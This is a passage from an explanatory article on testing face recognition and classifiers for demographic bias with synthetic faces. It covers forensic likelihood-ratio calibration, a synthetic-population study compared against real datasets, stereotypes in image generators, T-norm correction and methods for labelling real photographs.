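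The same design would work for faces if testers scanned volunteers, rendered their heads and photographed the volunteers in the same poses. Testers would then not need to find a real person who looks like a given synthetic one, which is nearly impossible.

### Likelihood ratios in forensic face comparison

The most thorough comparison with real faces comes from forensic work, where an examiner compares a suspect's photograph with, say, a still from a shop camera. A yes-or-no match doesn't tell a court how strong the evidence is. Laboratories therefore increasingly convert the recogniser's similarity score $s$ into a likelihood ratio:

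$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{p(s \mid \text{same person})}{p(s \mid \text{different people})}.$$

A ratio of 1,000 means that this score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show different people. The ratio is not the probability that the suspect is the person in the still. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10.

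To convert scores into ratios, a laboratory must first learn how often each score occurs from pairs of images with known identities, a step called calibration. A single calibration can give wrong ratios when it serves groups with different scores. Suppose that same-person pairs average 0.6 in groups A and B, while different-person pairs average 0 in A and 0.1 in B, all with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a pair that scores 0.4, the correct ratio is about 400 in group A and 12 in group B. A calibration on an equal mixture of the two groups gives 24 for everybody, which makes the evidence against a suspect from group B look twice as strong as it is.

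### A test with 4,991 synthetic people

Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, tested for this problem in seven open-source recognisers and System C, a commercial one in forensic use. Real surveillance images with known identities and enough people in every group hardly exist. SCface, one of the few such sets, has images of 130 people, most of them Croatian.

The synthetic people came from written descriptions that combined 18 ancestry groups with gender and five age bands, with hair, glasses, build and skin tone chosen at random. Text-to-image models generated a passport photo for each description. A vision-language model rejected photos that didn't match the description, and a face recogniser removed people whose similarity to somebody else in the set was 0.5 or more. An image editor placed the remaining 4,991 people in 13 everyday situations, such as a street at night or a shop.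 Geradts then degraded these scenes into CCTV stills, with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and simulated video from six types of camera. The test covered 689,484 pairs, and the two people in every different-person pair had the same ancestry and gender.

For each type of image, the recogniser used one threshold for everybody, set to give a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 over all groups together. On passport photos, the groups hardly differed. On CCTV stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average false match rate, while the European groups had almost no false matches. System C's results show how the errors varied with the type of image:

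| Images | Same-person pairs rejected | Highest false match rate, relative to the average (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday scenes, good quality | 13.2% | Afro-Caribbean, 3.7 (1.2 to 6.8) |
| CCTV stills | 17.1% | Afro-Caribbean, 3.4 (1.6 to 5.9) |
| Video | 44.0% | Indonesian, 2.5 (1.4 to 3.7) |

The gap is at least as large in good-quality scenes as in degraded ones, so low resolution alone can't be the cause. Adjusting for image quality, gender, age and features such as glasses in a statistical model reduced the effect of ancestry on different-person scores only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations.

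The result on passport photos needs an explanation, because NIST finds large differences between groups on frontal portraits of real people. The filter may be responsible. It compared passport photos and removed the highest similarities, using the same cutoff for every group. Those similarities cause false matches, so the filter may have removed much of the difference worth measuring.

Using a single calibration for all groups shifted the likelihood ratios as in the two-group example. Geradts compared them with the ratios from a separate calibration for each group and averaged the results over seven systems. Relative to the average group, the ratios were about two times too high for Indonesian faces and about 2.6 times too low for Northern European faces, a factor of more than five between the extremes. For System C, this factor was about 4.5 on video and 7.4 on CCTV stills.

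The recognisers largely agreed on the order of the groups. Of the 18 groups, 15 deviated from the average in the same direction in all seven recognisers with complete results. The newest recogniser was the most accurate on CCTV stills but had the widest spread between groups on video, so an upgrade can improve accuracy without making a recogniser fairer.

System C's default settings could have hidden much of this. The system ignores faces whose eyes are too close together in the image, and by default it found no face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces from CCTV and video. Lowering the minimum eye distance reduced that to 3.3%. An evaluation that drops such images without reporting it loses many of the conditions in which the groups differ most.

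### The same comparison on real faces

Geradts repeated the test on several sets of photographs. One set, FairFace, has 65,351 adult faces in seven racial categories, but it doesn't identify the people, so it can only be used to measure false matches. System C made the most false matches on Indian faces, at 2.5 times the rate of the median group, followed by Southeast Asian (2.1 times) and East Asian faces (1.2 times). The rates for Black and Middle Eastern faces were at the median, and those for Latino (0.7 times) and White faces (0.3 times) were below it. The correlation between the synthetic and real rankings was 0.75 for good-quality scenes, with a wide 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.93, and 0.57 for CCTV stills.

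Even on these photographs, the size of the gap depends on the cut-off used to exclude pairs that may show the same person. Geradts left out pairs with a similarity of 0.75 or more, because two pictures of one person would count as a false match. The highest false-match rate of any group was then 8.7 times the lowest. With a cut-off of 0.80, it was 15.7 times the lowest.

Two other sets, BFW and RFW, contain several web photographs of each person and so allow a test of likelihood ratios as well. Averaged over six open-source recognisers, the results were:

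| Group | False match rate, BFW | False match rate, RFW | Shift in likelihood ratio, BFW | Shift in likelihood ratio, RFW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| Black | 0.72 | 1.63 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.54 | −0.11 |

The false match rates are relative to the average. The shifts are in powers of ten, so a shift of +0.38 means that using one calibration for everyone makes the ratio 2.4 times too high compared with the average group.

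Geradts concludes that the direction of the bias comes from the recognisers, not the generator. The evidence for this is strong for White and Indian faces. White faces had by far the fewest false matches in every real set, and the likelihood ratios for Indian faces were too high in both BFW and RFW. The evidence is weaker for Black faces, which had fewer false matches than average on BFW, more than any other group on RFW, and a middling rate on FairFace, whereas the synthetic Afro-Caribbean faces were among the worst affected. The synthetic ranking was therefore right about White and Indian faces but not a reliable guide for the other groups.

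The size of the bias carried over less reliably. The spread in likelihood ratios on BFW was 0.77 to 1.17, depending on the recogniser, close to the synthetic estimate of about 0.75. On RFW it was only 0.21 to 0.36, although the false match rates differed more. RFW's photographs are clearer, so same-person and different-person scores lie far apart in every group, and a wrong calibration does little harm. Geradts did not run System C, the commercial product, on either set, so FairFace is the only check of its ranking.

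### Why the generator changes the size of the gap

Part of the synthetic gap comes from the generated images, since the filter discarded far more West African than Northern European candidates as near-duplicates. The remaining people were not all distinct either, since they included a pair with a similarity of 0.49. A recogniser confuses such pairs first when blur removes detail.

A few look-alikes are enough to distort a group's result. Suppose a recogniser falsely matches 0.1% of ordinary pairs and 5% of look-alike pairs. If 2% of a group's pairs are look-alikes, its false match rate is about 0.2%, twice that of a group with no look-alikes. Geradts also generated "twins" from one description with different random starting points, and the recognisers matched 47% to 66% of them on passport photos.

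The recogniser measures the similarity within each group, so a high value could still be due to the recogniser's own error. Geradts therefore compared each synthetic group with its real counterpart in FairFace. Synthetic faces were more alike than real ones in every group, but the difference was about twice as large for the non-White groups.

Running the same 1,008 descriptions through a second generator, FLUX.2 [klein], roughly halved the spread in likelihood ratios, from 0.70–0.94 to 0.37–0.48. In a fairer comparison, limited to the 593 people whom the filter kept in both sets, the spread fell by about a third, from 0.83–1.00 to 0.52–0.65.

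The smaller figure shouldn't be taken as the better estimate, because FLUX.2 made everybody look more alike (average different-person similarity of 0.33, against 0.15) and its ranking of the groups agreed less well with real faces (correlations of 0.36 to 0.46, against 0.75 to 0.82). The two results show how much the generator matters, but the true value may lie outside the range between them.

Geradts also compared all the synthetic passport photos with 69,719 real faces to check whether any reproduced a real person. The highest similarity was 0.835, which Geradts considers acceptable because two passport photos of the same synthetic person score higher. But 0.835 is well above 0.5, the level at which the filter treated two synthetic people as near-duplicates, so that face deserves a closer look before anyone concludes that it doesn't show a real person.

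### Synthetic faces as a reference group

Synthetic faces were more useful for correcting scores than for measuring the exact gap. Some faces score fairly high against almost everybody. T-norm, a method from speaker recognition, compares the questioned face with a reference group and rescales its score:

$$s' = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores against the reference group. Suppose that two questioned faces each score 0.42 against a suspect. One averages 0.10 against the reference group and the other 0.02, both with a standard deviation of 0.08. Their corrected scores are 4 and 5. The method needs no racial labels, which matters in court, where a separate calibration per group would require somebody to establish the suspect's group first.

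T-norm with 600 synthetic faces as the reference group roughly halved the ratio between the highest and lowest false match rates on RFW. A variant that uses only the 100 highest reference scores halved the spread in likelihood ratios on synthetic video. On SCface's real surveillance images, however, this variant gave 4% to 7% of different-person pairs a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly favours a match. Plain T-norm with a calibration learned entirely from synthetic stills gave misleading evidence in 0.5% of pairs, the same as a calibration learned from SCface itself. Geradts chose that combination after comparing several, so it needs confirmation on other surveillance images. SCface is also too uniform to show whether the combination is fair.

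### Stereotypes in face generators

Other studies have found the same uneven variety in widely used generators. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion XL drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. A gender classifier could do very well on such pictures by relying on beards, so the test would not show how well it classifies clean-shaven Middle Eastern men.

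The training data do not fully explain what a generator produces by default, so a tester has to measure its output. For the prompt "a photo of a person", Stable Diffusion XL produced 65% men, although AlDahoul and colleagues found men and women equally often in a sample of its training images.

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, measured how alike the faces produced by three generators were within each racial group. They took the average similarity between faces within a group and subtracted the average similarity between faces from different groups. In all three generators, faces that an automatic classifier labelled as Black were more alike than those of other groups. The differences among the other groups depended on the generator. For example, White faces were more alike than Asian faces in Stable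 Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

Generated faces can vary widely in skin tone and still resemble each other. Of the three models, the Stable Diffusion model produced the widest range of skin tones but also the highest average facial similarity. In Google's Imagen 4 Fast, the darkest faces had an average similarity of 0.405, against 0.183 for the next band of skin tones. The 0.405 average comes from only 40 images. Mucher and colleagues also had no matched real photographs, so part of the difference may come from the face recogniser used to measure similarity, or from shadows that made some faces count as dark.

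Asking an image generator for a facial expression can also change the age and race of the faces it produces. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with four Western and four Chinese models, asking for "a person" or for a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person. With "angry", the share of faces aged 20 to 39 fell from 80.3% to 40.4%, and the share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. With "disgusted", the share of White faces rose from 49.0% to 81.4%, and the share of Asian faces fell from 26.3% to 2.1%.

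These shifts can make expression look like the cause of errors that are due to age. Suppose a face detector misses 2% of people aged 20 to 39 and 8% of everyone else, whatever their expression. It would miss 3.2% of the neutral faces and 5.6% of the angry ones. A tester who compared only these two overall miss rates would report a weakness on angry faces.

Another problem was that several generators often drew frightened people with both hands over their faces. Wei and colleagues discarded pictures in which their software found no face. That was reasonable for an audit of generators, but in a test of a face detector, the same step would discard the detector's failures.

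Without an emotion in the prompt, only 1.3% of the faces were of Black women under 40, about a quarter of their share of the world's population, and four of the eight models generated none in 1,000 images. A tester can partly solve this by naming age, race and gender in the prompt. When Wei and colleagues did so, the generators mostly produced the requested people, but a prompt controls only the attributes it names. The prompt's language can also matter. The Chinese model Kolors generated 46.2% women from English prompts and 0.3% from Chinese ones, although the Chinese wording was gender-neutral.

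### Checking the generator

The easiest safeguard is to run the same descriptions through a second generator, preferably from a different developer. A performance gap that changes direction between generators is not ready to report. If both generators show the same direction, the gap is better supported, though they can share a stereotype because they learned from similar web images. All eight models in Wei and colleagues' audit were biased toward young faces, so agreement among them on older people would be weaker evidence than it seems.

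The next check uses the same recogniser to compare similarity within each group on synthetic and real faces. Suppose that pairs of different people in group A have an average similarity of 0.20 in the synthetic set and 0.15 in photographs, and that the figures for group B are 0.12 and 0.11. The groups then differ by 0.08 in the synthetic set and 0.04 in photographs, so the generator added half of the synthetic difference. A tester could add more varied faces to group A before measuring false matches. Deleting look-alikes from both groups is riskier, because real populations contain look-alikes too.

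For a gender or age classifier, counting visible features is more informative than the recogniser's similarity scores. Fifty pictures per group are enough to notice that every man has a beard or every older woman has short grey hair.

### A small sample of real photographs

Checking the generator does not replace real photographs of each subgroup, which standard collections rarely supply. *SynthFaces* (2026) reports that, according to automatic labels, White faces make up 63% to 88% of the pairs in five common face recognition benchmarks.

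A small sample can confirm a large weakness. If a classifier's error is 30% in a suspect subgroup and 10% in the comparison group, a tester with 50 photographs of each can estimate the difference of 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 8 points. To establish a difference between 12% and 10% with similar confidence, the tester would need more than 2,000 photographs of each. It therefore makes sense to use generated images to choose a few suspect subgroups, and to use the photographs to test those. If the photographs and generated images are matched, the tester can also use prediction-powered inference to correct the estimate from the generated images.

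Real images are also the right ones to use for setting the threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a classifier of chest scans on equal numbers of real and synthetic images. It was 99.6% accurate on the real images and 98.7% accurate on the synthetic ones, so it made about three times as many errors on the synthetic images. Measures that don't depend on a threshold changed by less than 1%. Choosing the threshold on separate real scans and using it for both sets roughly halved the gap between real and synthetic images on two threshold-dependent scores. Choosing it on the synthetic test set narrowed the gap further, but doing that fits the classifier to the generator.

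Knott and colleagues' automatic method can supply the identity labels for face recognition. Their program searches the web for recent pictures using a list of names, and each recogniser under test scores every pair of pictures found under the same name. The search also returns pictures of strangers, but only pictures of the right person score high against one another.

If 12 of 20 pictures show the right person, the table of scores contains a 12-by-12 block of values near 1. This block has an eigenvalue of about 12, and the corresponding eigenvector has large entries for those 12 pictures and entries near zero for the rest. The program keeps a name only if each recogniser's scores give exactly one eigenvalue above 4, and it settles doubtful pictures by majority vote. It doesn't store the images.

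The resulting labels matched human labels for 99.5% of pictures in a set of celebrities and 97.8% in a larger set of Olympic athletes. A test takes from about one day for 2,000 pictures to four weeks for 60,000. The method reliably found large differences between groups but was less precise when errors were rare.

The method can miss failures on subgroups because it takes its labels from the recognisers under test. If most of them fail to recognise a person in a picture, the method treats that person as a stranger and leaves the picture out of the same-person pairs. Knott and colleagues accept that this makes their estimates slightly too favourable, and they advise using hand-labelled data for very low resolution, masks, identical twins and large age differences. A tester who suspects that recognisers do poorly on older women in profile should label those pictures by hand, which took Knott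 and colleagues about 12 seconds each.

Real photographs also reintroduce confounders. The celebrity set had only ten celebrities per group, and the differences between groups did not follow the same pattern among the athletes, who often wore goggles or grimaced. Knott and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent bias came from the photographs. If a recogniser does worse on a group in such pictures, a tester can generate images of that group with and without goggles to see whether the goggles or group membership explains the difference.
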